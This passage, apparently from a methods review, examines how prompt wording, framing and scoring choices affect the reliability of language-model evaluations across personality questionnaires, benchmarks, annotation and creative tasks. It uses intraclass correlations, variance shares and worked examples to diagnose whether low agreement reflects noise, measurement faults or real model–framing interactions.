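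When a model received equivalent prompts for the same persona and Big Five statement, its answers differed on average by between 0.50 points (Ministral-3-3B) and 1.05 points (Qwen3-0.6B) on a five-point scale. Larger Llama and Qwen models tended to be more stable than the smallest ones, but in the Ministral and Gemma families the smallest model was the most stable on this questionnaire.

In almost all the models, changing the task instruction or the option symbols changed the answers more than paraphrasing the statement or the persona did. The Qwen models were especially sensitive to instructions and the Llama models to symbols. Llama-3.2-1B's answers barely changed when some components were varied, but this stability was not a good sign, because they also barely changed when it was assigned a different persona. The model had apparently failed to use the information.

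To compare these effects with those of the personas, Schwager and colleagues calculated an artifact share, which is the variation explained by the four equivalent components divided by the variation explained by those components and the personas together. For example, if personas explained 20% of the variation, instructions 15%, symbols 10%, and the two kinds of paraphrase together 5%, the artifact share would be 30/(30 + 20) = 60%. The share exceeded 50% for most models and most statements. Personas mattered more in larger models, but the share still exceeded 50% for some statements at 14 billion parameters.

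These shares matter more for the level of a persona's score than for comparisons between personas. If replacing numbers with letters raises every persona's score by half a step, the artifact share rises, but the differences between personas stay the same. Comparisons suffer only from interactions, where a change in format affects some personas differently from others, and Schwager and colleagues included only main effects. They note that much of the variation remained unexplained because of interactions. Comparisons between personas could therefore also be unreliable, but the artifact share does not measure this.

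The personas may also have included too little detail about personality. One is a 28-year-old who enjoys home projects, street photography and yoga and sometimes puts off financial reviews. It is hard to tell from this whether she is quarrelsome or anxious. Five personas with stronger traits would probably have differed more, which would have lowered the artifact share.

One rewording of this persona does not seem equivalent, because it turns occasional delay over finances into "financial struggles" and "economic pressure". But such changes in meaning cannot explain the main finding, since persona wording was among the components with the smallest effects. Another concern is that many models assigned 10–15% of their probability to something other than the five options, and the two larger Ministral models assigned over 30%. The researchers rescaled the probabilities of the five options to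 add up to 100%. The larger Qwen models assigned almost no probability to anything else and still varied considerably between prompts.

### Stable within a situation, different between situations

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBENCH*, changed the situation instead of the wording. They gave models a 60-statement personality questionnaire, first in a neutral context and then after telling them that they were in one of six places, such as a bar or workplace, or going through one of six life events, such as divorce or unemployment. They tested four models and two agent systems, AutoGen and CAMEL, both of which ran on GPT-4o-mini. They reported these ICCs for five of the six:

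| System | Neutral, one run | Neutral, average of runs | With a situation, one run | With a situation, average of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| CAMEL | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

These coefficients appear to measure agreement between repeated runs rather than between situations, since Yu and colleagues describe them as the reliability of repeated assessments. Each coefficient is for a single system, so the objects of measurement must be statements or traits within that system. The coefficients are therefore more like Huang's comparison of repeats than the coefficients of 0.79 to 0.97 across forms.

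The single-run columns are the better guide to the effect of adding a situation. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the neutral averages in the table correspond to five runs, but GPT-4o-mini's average with a situation corresponds to about three. Five runs would have raised that average from 0.85 to 0.90, so most of the apparent fall from its neutral average of 0.91 comes from averaging fewer runs. All the averages may also be too high, because the researchers repeated any trial whose averaged ICC was 0.8 or lower.

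A system can give nearly the same answers every time within one situation and very different answers in another. AutoGen had one of the highest single-run ICCs, 0.91 with a situation, yet its conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several places, on a scale with a maximum of 60. For some other systems, the paper's tables give much smaller changes than its text and figures do, so the exact size of such shifts is uncertain.

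Such a shift is not necessarily a fault. People who have just lost their jobs may also describe themselves differently, and the prompts told the models to immerse themselves in the situation and mentioned that it might influence their answers. The prompts also included the model's earlier scores, which could have encouraged it to repeat or change them. These situations change the content of the prompt, so their effects should not be added to the effects of paraphrases.

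### Statements that point in opposite directions

Personality questionnaires often include a version of the approve/oppose check. Agreeing with a forward-keyed statement such as "I worry about things" indicates more neuroticism, while agreeing with a reverse-keyed one such as "I keep my cool" indicates less. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) used both kinds of statement to separate traits from a habit of choosing high or low numbers.

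On a scale from 1 to 5, let F be a model's average answer to the forward-keyed statements and R its average answer to the reverse-keyed ones. The trait then has the estimate 3 + (F − R)/2, and the bias has the estimate (F + R)/2 − 3. Two invented models show the difference:

| Model | F | R | Neuroticism from forward-keyed statements | Neuroticism from reverse-keyed statements | Estimated trait | Estimated bias |
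|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A test with only forward-keyed statements would give X and Y the same score. The reverse-keyed statements, scored as 6 − R, distinguish X, which describes itself as neurotic, from Y, which agrees with everything.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-statement questionnaire to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. Across people, F and R correlated between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five traits, as expected if traits drive the answers. Across models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81.

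Converting the reverse-keyed answers to trait scores changes the sign of the correlation, so the two halves of the neuroticism test correlated at −0.68 across models. Models that scored higher on neuroticism in one half tended to score lower in the other. A consistency ICC between the halves would be negative, so the test provided no evidence of lasting differences in neuroticism between the models.

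The correlation r between F and R also gives the share of variance due to bias. If trait and bias are independent and noise is ignored, the covariance of F and R is the bias variance minus the trait variance, and the variance of each is the sum of the two. The bias share is therefore (1 + r)/2. For neuroticism, it was (1 + 0.68)/2 = 84% in models and (1 − 0.82)/2 = 9% in people. Across all five traits, it ranged from 81% to 90% in models and from 9% to 16% in people.

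Differences in content between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements are a poor explanation for the result. The statements are not exact opposites, since someone can worry a great deal and still keep calm, but the same statements gave consistent scores in people. Trouble with words such as "not" is also an unlikely explanation, because the correlations hardly changed when Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis without reverse-keyed statements that contained negation.

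The high bias share could partly reflect small differences in traits between the models, since most of them were trained to be helpful assistants. When traits vary little, any bias makes up a larger share of the total variance. The bias still harms comparisons, because an evaluator who uses a mostly forward-keyed questionnaire will mainly rank the models by their preference for high numbers.

A questionnaire with this fault can look very reliable. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks measuring personality and attitudes to risk. When all or nearly all the items pointed the same way, Cronbach's alpha, the reliability coefficient introduced with the averaged ICCs, was 0.85 to 0.96 for models. When the directions were balanced, alpha was around zero or below, and as low as −0.52 on one task. The share of reverse-keyed items correlated with the average correlation between items at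 −0.95 for models, but only −0.41 for people. The pattern persisted in ten prompting conditions that varied the order of the options, the way of reading the answers, and whether the models could see earlier questions.

The average absolute bias was 0.23 for the ten proprietary models and 0.48 for the 46 open ones, compared with 0.09 for the average human profile. Five of the open models each answered every statement with the same number, but removing them left the correlations between F and R at 0.55 to 0.74. Model size was only weakly related to bias. Some models were biased toward high numbers and others toward low ones, so a general tendency to please the user would not explain the pattern.

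### A consistent self-description that does not match behaviour

Questionnaires written for people contain statements that may make little sense for a model, such as those about enjoying parties. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 items about what language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times.

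The answers formed five factors, or groups of items that vary together: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The questionnaire is excellent by the usual internal standards, since alpha was at least 0.930 for each factor and scores from repeated runs correlated at 0.965 or higher.

Agreement disappeared when the form of the question changed. For each of 12 tendencies, Contreras wrote 20 direct statements for models to rate and five scenarios with four possible responses each. The models' ranking on the statements had an average correlation of −0.067 with their ranking on the scenarios. With only five scenarios per tendency, noise may have lowered this figure, and choosing a response to a scenario differs in content from describing oneself in general. Still, a correlation this close to zero gives no support for treating the two forms as interchangeable measures of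 one trait.

This result is reasonably comparable to that of Meyer and colleagues, because both studies compare models and change the questions used to measure a trait. In both, scores that looked reliable with one type of question did not carry over to the other. The studies differ on whether balanced statements can produce a high alpha. Contreras's direct statements did, although about half were reverse-keyed. These new statements may capture real differences in how models describe themselves. The high alpha could also reflect selection, since Contreras kept only the 100 of 240 direct statements that fitted the factors best, which tends to raise alpha.

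Contreras then compared the self-descriptions with behaviour. The models answered 20 ordinary user prompts five times each, and 151 people rated 300 of the 2,500 responses for the same five qualities. The average correlation between a model's self-description and these ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Unreliable ratings could partly explain the low correlation, but they would still have allowed correlations of 0.55 to 0.78.

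Verbosity came closest, with a correlation of 0.40, but its interval included zero. Guardedness, the quality that people rated most reliably, had a correlation of −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, and people rated it as much more guarded.

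Checking the questionnaire only against language model judges could have made its responsiveness scores look valid. The models' self-descriptions of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by three language model judges, but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras treats it as suggestive. Controlling for the length and formatting of the responses did not weaken the agreement with the language model judges.

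## Agreement across wordings in benchmarks, annotation and creative tasks

Published estimates of the share of variance due to wording run from about 2% to about half, even for tasks with an answer key or scoring rule. Much of this range comes from differences in what the researchers changed and how they calculated the share.

### Typos, padding and paraphrases

In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues made four groups of changes to six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and GPQA, a very hard science test. Word-level changes included typos, missing short words and stray spaces. Padding added five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks to each end of the prompt. Added context included a persona or an emotional appeal. The fourth group was three kinds of paraphrase written by GPT-4o. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy five of the eight models lost under the worst change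 in each group.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing lowered scores only slightly, except for GPT-5. Its score fell by 4.6 to 5.7 points under the three kinds of paraphrase, but it also fell by 3.7 points when the researchers merely added spaces around punctuation, so the losses are hard to attribute to phrasing. The word-level changes were severe, since each word had a 50% chance of getting typos.

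Wording accounted for about half of the variance in right and wrong answers in most of the open models, and for more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. If a model answers 75% of questions correctly, a share of one half means that two randomly chosen versions of the same question will differ in correctness about 19% of the time. This is because the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19, half of it lies between versions, and the chance that two versions differ is twice the variance between them. For a model with 79% accuracy and a share of one quarter, they will differ about 8% of the time. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so the shares include random variation between runs and are upper bounds on the effect of wording.

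The share of variance between versions was over half on MMLU and GPQA but lower on the other four tests. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have reached similar ability on MMLU and GPQA, but they calculated the variances within each model before pooling them, so similarity between models cannot raise the share. Guessing is a better explanation for GPQA. If a model guesses among four options and every new wording produces a new guess, it is right about 25% of the time on every question, so nearly all the variance lies between versions.

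### Stable rankings and lower scores

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study of paraphrases alone, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six tests. They gave all the versions to 34 models, keeping the instruction and the order of the options the same. They scored each model on 1,000 tests, each made up of one randomly chosen version of every question.

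Most models did worse on the mixed tests than on the original questions, including 28 of the 34 on MMLU, but their ranking hardly changed. Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was above 0.9 on every test. Ignoring ties, more than 95% of pairs kept their order.

This is high consistency with lower absolute agreement. How much lower depends on how widely the models' scores differ. Their average scores ran from 24% to 87%, with a standard deviation of 22 points. Suppose paraphrasing lowered every score by 3 points. Consistency would be 1, and the variance component for wording would be 3²/2 = 4.5. Absolute agreement would still be 22²/(22² + 4.5) = 0.99 across all 34 models, but only 2.5/(2.5 + 4.5) = 0.36 across the best five, which scored 83% to 87% and had a variance of 2.5. The coefficient for all 34 models therefore would not show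 that the drop is large enough to mislead a buyer who compares one strong model's score on the original questions with another's on paraphrases.

The design also made a stable ranking more likely, because each question had its own paraphrases and the instruction never changed. The high τ therefore does not show whether the ranking would stay stable if the instruction shared by all the questions were reworded.

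Individual answers were less stable than the ranking. On average, models chose the same option under all six versions for 70–85% of questions. Weak models raise this average. Six models scored about 24%, roughly what a model would get by choosing the same option every time. If those six never changed an answer, the other 28 would have averaged 64–82%. Accuracy and consistency were negatively correlated among models with up to 15 billion parameters (−0.51) and positively correlated among larger models (0.79).

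Lunardi and colleagues suspect that scores fell partly because models had seen the original questions in training. Scores did drop somewhat more often on older tests, but with only six tests the correlation was not statistically significant. Faulty paraphrases may also have contributed, since the researchers had not yet checked them by hand. They had told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way", which could spoil questions in HellaSwag, a test in which models choose how a passage continues.

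### Does strict scoring exaggerate the effect?

Hua and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. Under *rigid answer matching*, an answer counts only if it has a particular form, such as a letter in a set place. *Log-likelihood scoring* uses the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, regardless of its written reply. Either method can mark an answer wrong because a new prompt changed how the model expressed it. When Hua and colleagues had a language model judge the replies instead, scores varied much less between prompts and rankings agreed better.

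Some of Brittlebench's largest effects support this objection. The scoring program read only the letter a model placed between two answer tags. When the prompts included worked examples, padding with quotation marks cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%. Guessing among four or five options would be correct 20–25% of the time, so the program probably found no readable answer in many replies.

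Strict scoring is sometimes justified, though. Romanou and colleagues inserted spaces into words in the prompts of HumanEval, a programming test. Models copied the broken words into their code, which then failed to run, so a user could not have used it even if its logic was right.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) later tested free-form answers, which avoid the problem of reading option letters. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, they gave 13 models paraphrased questions about facts and mathematics, at settings meant to remove randomness. They scored equivalent numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer. Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points, and never by more than 7.3, which fits Hua and colleagues' view.

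Individual answers were less consistent than overall accuracy. Qwen-3 1.7B had an accuracy of 16.9% on TruthfulQA, both on the original questions and by majority vote across reworded versions, but the majority label differed from the original one on 23% of questions. Changes to and from "correct" cancelled out, and the rest were between "incorrect" and a third label, "not attempted". On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics without that third label, the share of questions whose label changed ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4.1-Mini to 17.7% for Qwen-3 0.6B.

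GPT-4.1 gave conflicting results across versions on 15% of the GSM8K problems, and Qwen-3 0.6B on 48%. People who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed 92–98% of the time that both questions asked exactly the same thing, so a few paraphrases probably did change the question. But all the models received the same paraphrases, so faulty ones can't explain that spread, and most of the smaller model's conflicts must have another cause. Better scoring removes some large swings in average scores, but it does not make a weak model's individual answers stable.

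### Labelling texts with different prompts

In annotation, researchers use a model's labels as data, so changes to individual labels matter even if the average stays the same. Liu measured how often pairs of the 20 prompts described earlier produced the same label for the same text. When GPT-4o mini sorted questions by the type of answer they call for, two prompts agreed on about 71% of questions on average. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, ranged in accuracy from 39.2% to 75.6% depending on the prompt.

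Formality explained little of this variation. Formal prompts scored about 4 points higher than conversational ones on average, but the standard deviation between prompts of the same style was 5.5 to 10.8 points. An evaluator who compared one formal prompt with one conversational prompt could easily have found that the conversational one scored higher.

Liu's second task was to rate 1,200 statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact on six grades of truth. The prompts seemed to agree much better than on the first task. Much of the difference comes from how agreement was calculated, though Liu concluded that factual knowledge anchors a model's answers. Liu first gave partial credit for nearby grades. With six evenly spaced grades, even two sets of random labels would agree 61% on that measure, compared with 17% if only identical labels count. When Liu counted only identical labels, agreement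 between pairs of prompts was 46–71%, no better than the 71% average on the first task. Agreement varied less from pair to pair, but this doesn't mean that the labels were more stable.

On the first task, taking the majority label from several prompts increased agreement. With ten prompts in each vote, agreement between votes rose to about 95% for GPT-4o mini. If Liu drew the sets at random from the same 20 prompts, two sets of ten would share five prompts on average, and this overlap would account for some of the agreement. Majority labels from two researchers who each wrote their own ten prompts would probably agree less.

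Prompts can also have a small average effect but large interactions. In Hardy and Kim's study of lesson transcripts, the prompt's main effect accounted for only 2% of the variance in rating error (not in the ratings themselves), with an interval from 0 to 58%. The interaction of model, prompt and transcript accounted for 14%, and all the separately estimated components that involve the prompt add up to about 24%. A prompt that reduced one model's error on one lesson could thus increase it on another lesson, so it is hard to find a prompt that is better in general. None of these figures isolates paraphrasing, because the prompts were different techniques, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

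### Uses for a plastic bottle

Creative tasks have no single correct answer, but researchers can score the replies by a fixed rule. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle. They used ten prompts and collected 100 responses from each model to each prompt, 12,000 in total. An automated system rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured fluency by counting the ideas in each response.

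| Source | Share of originality variance | Share of fluency variance |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model × prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated responses | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The 36.4% includes the effects of different prompting strategies, so it doesn't measure sensitivity to paraphrasing alone. Five of the ten prompts were different strategies, such as telling the model it was the most creative person on the planet or telling it to avoid generic ideas. Only four were minor variations on the baseline: a rewording, a change of format, a new order and added spelling errors. Haase and colleagues publish the mean and standard deviation for every combination, which makes it possible to recalculate the shares for the baseline and these four alone. The prompt's share then falls to about 10%, and the model's rises to about two-thirds.

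Even the 10% partly reflects changes of meaning. The reworded prompt, which had the highest average of the five, asked for ideas "that go beyond typical uses", a stronger request for originality than the baseline's.

The reported interval for the 36.4% share runs only from 35.8% to 37.1% because Haase and colleagues resampled responses but kept the same ten prompts. That interval is suitable for claims about those prompts, but ten prompts are too few to estimate the share precisely for prompts in general. If prompt effects are normally distributed and the other variance components stay fixed, the share could be anywhere from about 21% to 66%.

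The creative persona cut the average number of ideas from 58 to 20, even though the prompts account for only 4.2% of the variance in fluency, a share Haase and colleagues describe as negligible. The share is small because the models differed even more, from 11 ideas per response for Mistral Nemo to over 150 for GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.2. An analysis of percentage changes would give the two GPT models less weight and could well give the prompt a larger share.

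### Creatures and organisms

A second creative test provides better evidence on close rewordings. In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) asked ten models to describe a creature on an alien planet. They scored each description from 0 to 10 by counting the features, such as body symmetry or movement, that differ in kind from those of Earth animals. To study wording, they wrote five alternatives to the original prompt and collected ten descriptions from each model for each alternative.

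The rank correlations between the models' scores under pairs of wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. Only one of the 15 pairs reached 0.9. The ICCs for a single wording, calculated from the published averages, are 0.78 for consistency and 0.59 for absolute agreement, with the main effect of wording accounting for about 25% of the variance.

Part of the disagreement is random variation between runs. If descriptions vary as much under the new wordings as under the original one, averaging so few of them accounts for about half of the residual. Averaging many more would raise consistency to about 0.87 and absolute agreement to about 0.64.

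Most of the shift in average scores comes from two wordings that arguably changed the question. One asked for an "organism" and another for a "living being", while the other four, including the original, asked for a "creature". An organism may be a plant or a microbe, which has no legs or head. The average score was 6.5 for "organism" and 5.5 for "living being", but between 4.1 and 4.5 for the four "creature" prompts, which differed no more than expected from residual variation. The rank correlations between those four still ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, so using only "creature" prompts would stabilize the average score but not the ranking.

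Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen advise against comparing scores from different wordings and recommend using the exact prompt. This makes the results repeatable, but the ranking may then depend on that prompt. Averaging over a fixed set of wordings would keep the results repeatable and make the ranking less dependent on any one prompt.

### Why the shares differ so much

| Study | What changed | Wording's share | Share of what |
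|---|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues | Typos, padding, context and paraphrases | About half in most open models | One model's single right or wrong answers |
| Haase and colleagues | Strategies and minor variations | 36% | Originality of single responses from 12 models |
| Haase and colleagues, recalculated | Minor variations only | About 10% | The same |
| Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, recalculated | Close rewordings | About 25% | Average scores of ten models |
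| Messing | Four wordings of the MMLU instructions | 2.7% | Average accuracy |
| Hardy and Kim | Prompting techniques | 2% | Squared error of single ratings |

The kind of variant matters most when a study mixes strategies with rewordings, as the drop from 36% to 10% shows. But even a small vocabulary change can have a large effect if it changes the task, as the word "organism" did.

The shares also depend on whether the total includes differences between models. Romanou and colleagues analysed each model separately, so their total contains none. If Haase and colleagues had excluded these differences, the prompt's share of originality variance would have risen from 36% to 62% with the same responses. When the total does include them, adding one very weak model lowers wording's share because the models then differ more.

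Analysing single answers instead of averages can change the share even more. In the earlier example, a model gives the safer answer to 70% of items, and rewording a shared instruction moves its score by a standard deviation of 3 points. On a scale from 0 to 100, single answers have a variance of about 2,100, and the instruction contributes 3² = 9, or 0.4%. In an average over 1,000 items, differences between items and run noise shrink to about 2.1, but the instruction still contributes 9, so its share rises to 81%.

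The effects of paraphrasing individual items, by contrast, largely cancel out in an average. This is why, in Romanou and colleagues' results, rewording can account for up to half of the variance in single answers while paraphrases leave the average accuracy of most models almost unchanged.

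## What low agreement across framings means

A low coefficient across framings can come from random variation in the answers, faulty questions, a set of models that hardly differ, or models that actually respond to the framing. Each cause calls for a different remedy. Evaluators can check for the simpler causes first, mostly with data they already have.

| Pattern in the data | Likely reading | Next step |
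|---|---|---|
| Two runs of one framing disagree almost as much as two framings do | Run noise | Add items or runs, then recalculate |
| Consistency is much higher than absolute agreement | A shift common to all models | Compare models only under the same framings, and report levels separately for each framing |
| Models change places by more than noise can explain | An interaction of models and framings | Repeat the test with new items and runs |
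| A few items produce most of the disagreement | An effect confined to those items | Read the answers to them and write new paraphrases |
| Most scores are close to 0 or 100% | Floor or ceiling | Use items on which the models differ |
| People also answer the versions differently | Variants that differ in meaning | Treat them as separate questions |
| The interval for the ICC runs from low to high | Too few models or framings | Collect more data before drawing a conclusion |

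More than one row can apply to the same test.

### Checking the simpler causes

Run noise comes first because it can produce results that look like most of the other patterns. If two runs of one framing correlate at only 0.5 across models, two different framings will rarely correlate more strongly.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, propose a way to distinguish a language model judge's sensitivity to wording from general imprecision in its scores. They give the judge the same texts under its original instructions and under versions with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms, then fit a statistical model in which each text has one underlying quality, whatever the instructions. One statistic measures how much the spread of quality among texts with the same rating changes between versions of the instructions. The other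 is the share of variance in estimated quality that reflects real differences between the texts. If this share is above 0.7 but the first statistic is high, the main problem is sensitivity to wording. If the share is low, Choi and colleagues attribute the problem to the judge itself.

The study's method has two gaps. The judges ran at temperature zero, which hides most of the noise between runs. The first statistic would also hardly change if a version lowered every rating by one point, because texts that shared a rating would still share one.

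The ICC can detect a shift of this kind. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating the one-way, absolute-agreement and consistency forms together. Three nearly equal values suggest that no condition shifts all the scores, while a consistency value above the absolute-agreement value suggests that one does. In the original four-model example, the values were 0.82, 0.83 and 0.93 respectively. The mean square for framings was 400/48 = 8.3 times the residual mean square, and noise alone would produce a ratio that large only about 2% of the time. An evaluator can use all three forms for diagnosis as long as they have already decided which one to report as the result.

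If consistency is low too, the framing changes the differences between models. That may be a real finding, but a few odd items can also produce it. If a model reverses its answers to five of 50 dilemmas under one framing, its score can move by 10 percentage points. Evaluators can find such items by leaving out one dilemma at a time and recalculating consistency. The raw answers may then show that a paraphrase dropped a detail, or that the model reacts unusually to one topic.

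Scores clustered near one end of the scale also lower the ICC, because they leave little variation to measure. In *Adaptation of the Motivational Interviewing Skills Code to Identify Client Language*, raters scored counselling sessions on several qualities and gave mostly 4s and 5s. No quality had an ICC above 0.43, yet the raters were within one point of each other 77–100% of the time. That second figure is weak evidence of agreement, because two raters who tossed a coin between 4 and 5 would be within one point every time. Neither figure shows whether the raters could have told good sessions from bad ones, and a test on which all models score 97% has the same problem.

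Human answers can show when variants differ in meaning. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of 30 moral scenarios by altering a few letters or words in each. On average, people rated someone who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" at −2.94, which is clearly immoral, and someone who did it "to shave him" at 0.48. GPT-4o mini, a small and by now old model, gave −3.90 and −3.82. These similar ratings would have raised an agreement coefficient even though the model missed the difference in meaning.

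Catching smaller changes of meaning takes careful readers. *AfriSyCo* (Awuni, Gyening and Owusu, 2026), a study of whether models abandon correct answers under pressure, had native speakers of six African languages check 36 translated prompts before use. The reviewers removed wording that could imply that an answer option was already wrong, which would have changed the condition the prompt was meant to test.

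The last check is whether the study has enough models and framings to support any diagnosis. For reliability studies in general, Koo and Li recommend at least 30 varied subjects and three raters. Few studies of framings include 30 models. In the four-model example, the interval for absolute agreement ran from 0.24 to 0.99, so the data are compatible with anything from very poor to nearly perfect agreement.

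### The same error with more similar models

An ICC can also be low because the models are alike. Suppose the four models had averaged 44, 48, 52 and 56 instead of 20, 40, 60 and 80, with the same framing shifts and the same residuals:

| Model | Framing 1 | Framing 2 | Framing 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 38 | 54 | 44 |
| B | 32 | 54 | 58 | 48 |
| C | 42 | 58 | 56 | 52 |
| D | 46 | 50 | 72 | 56 |
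| Mean | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 |

The mean square for models is now 3 × (6² + 2² + 2² + 6²)/3 = 80, so the model component is (80 − 48)/3 = 10.7. Nothing else in the analysis changes.

| | Original means | Closer means |
|---|---|---|
| Model component | 650.7 | 10.7 |
| Framing component | 88 | 88 |
| Residual | 48 | 48 |
| Consistency | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| Absolute agreement | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Standard error of one score, for comparisons | 6.9 points | 6.9 points |
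| Standard error of one score, for levels | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |

Changing the framing moves the scores by exactly as much in the second set of models as in the first, so the lower coefficients don't mean that the second set is more sensitive to wording. A safety team with a pass mark faces the same error of 11.7 points in both cases. A buyer who wants the best model has a harder choice with the second set, because C comes first under framing 2 and D under the other two. To reach a consistency of 0.80, the buyer would need to average the scores from 18 framings.

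Psychologists have found a similar problem in experiments on people. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) tested students twice, three weeks apart, on tasks that produce some of the most repeatable effects in psychology. In one, the flanker task, people press a key to show which way an arrow points, and they respond more slowly when the arrows around it point the other way.

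In the first group of students, reaction times with matching arrows had an ICC of 0.74 and a standard error of 24 milliseconds. The slowdown from opposing arrows had a smaller standard error, 15 milliseconds, but an ICC of only 0.40. Nearly everyone slows down by a similar amount, so even a small error is large compared with the differences between people. If one ignores any general change between sessions, these figures imply that lasting differences between people had a standard deviation of about 12 milliseconds for the slowdown and about 40 for reaction times.

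A framing effect can behave in the same way. If an oppose question lowers every model's score by about 15 points, the effect is real and easy to repeat, but we may not be able to tell reliably which model it affects most. *Are we capturing individual differences?*, a study of social cognition tasks, concludes that researchers should measure reliability in every study, because it depends on the sample as well as the test.

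Evaluators should therefore report the standard error, in score units, beside the ICC. The standard error shows how far a framing moves a score, and the ICC shows whether that shift is large compared with the differences between these models.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Koo and Li suggest calling an ICC poor below 0.50, moderate from 0.50 to 0.75, good from 0.75 to 0.90 and excellent above 0.90. They cite a 2000 textbook of clinical research by Portney and Watkins, and note that no standard values for acceptable reliability exist. Other scales use different cutoffs. The counselling study, following criteria by Cicchetti, calls 0.43 "fair", though it would be poor on Koo and Li's scale. Hedge and colleagues cite a scale on which 0.4 counts as moderate, 0.6 as good and 0.8 as excellent.

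Some arithmetic shows what the numbers mean. If the effects follow bell curves, one can calculate how often a single framing would put two randomly chosen models in the right order:

| Consistency | Variance between models, relative to error | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.2 times | 64% |
| 0.50 | 1 times | 75% |
| 0.75 | 3 times | 83% |
| 0.90 | 9 times | 90% |

The share of model pairs ranked in the wrong order doesn't change abruptly at an ICC of 0.75 or 0.90. Even with "excellent" reliability, one pair in ten is misordered. That may be fine for studying whether larger models tend to score higher, but not for deciding which of two similar models to buy. Liljequist and colleagues likewise write that whether an ICC is good enough should depend on its intended use.

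A fixed cut-off also ignores uncertainty. Koo and Li advise readers to apply the bands to the 95% interval instead of the estimate. By that rule, the absolute agreement of 0.83 in the original example could be anything from poor to excellent. The bands give people a shared vocabulary, but a decision needs a limit based on its own requirements, such as the largest error in points that a safety team can accept around its pass mark.

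### Three readings of a real interaction

If simpler causes are ruled out and framings do raise some models' scores while lowering others', the test may be faulty, with one framing measuring something other than the intended tendency. It is also possible that the models have stable tendencies that depend on the context, or that they have no lasting tendency of the kind the test is supposed to measure.

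Personality psychologists argued over similar alternatives for decades. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed studies of behavior and found that measures of the same trait in different situations rarely correlated above about 0.30. Some readers concluded that broad traits hardly exist. Defenders of traits replied that a single act is a poor measure of a trait, and that averages over many occasions are much more stable.

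In 1995, Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed another answer, which treated the variation between situations as part of a person's character and described it with "if–then" patterns. Two children can have the same average level of aggression, but one may become aggressive when other children tease them and the other when an adult warns them. Observations at a summer camp showed that such patterns recurred to some extent in the same child, which would not happen if the variation were only error.

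Evaluators can test for recurrence much more easily, because they can question the same version of a model as often as they like. They can give the models new dilemmas under the same framings, recalculate the residuals, and correlate them with the original ones. For the four-model example, the expected correlation can be calculated from the variance components in the section on generalizability theory. The residual variance of 48 consisted of 30 from the lasting interaction of models and framings, 300/50 = 6 from effects specific to single dilemmas, and 600/50 = 12 from run noise. Only the 30 would recur with 50 new dilemmas, so the expected correlation is 30/48 = 0.63. With 500 new dilemmas in each set, it would be 30/31.8 = 0.94. If the models had no lasting reaction to the framings, the expected correlation would be zero.

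Four models and three framings leave only six independent residuals, so the observed correlation could differ a good deal from these values. A correlation near zero in such a small study would be weak evidence that the models have no lasting tendency. The same result with 20 models would be much stronger evidence.

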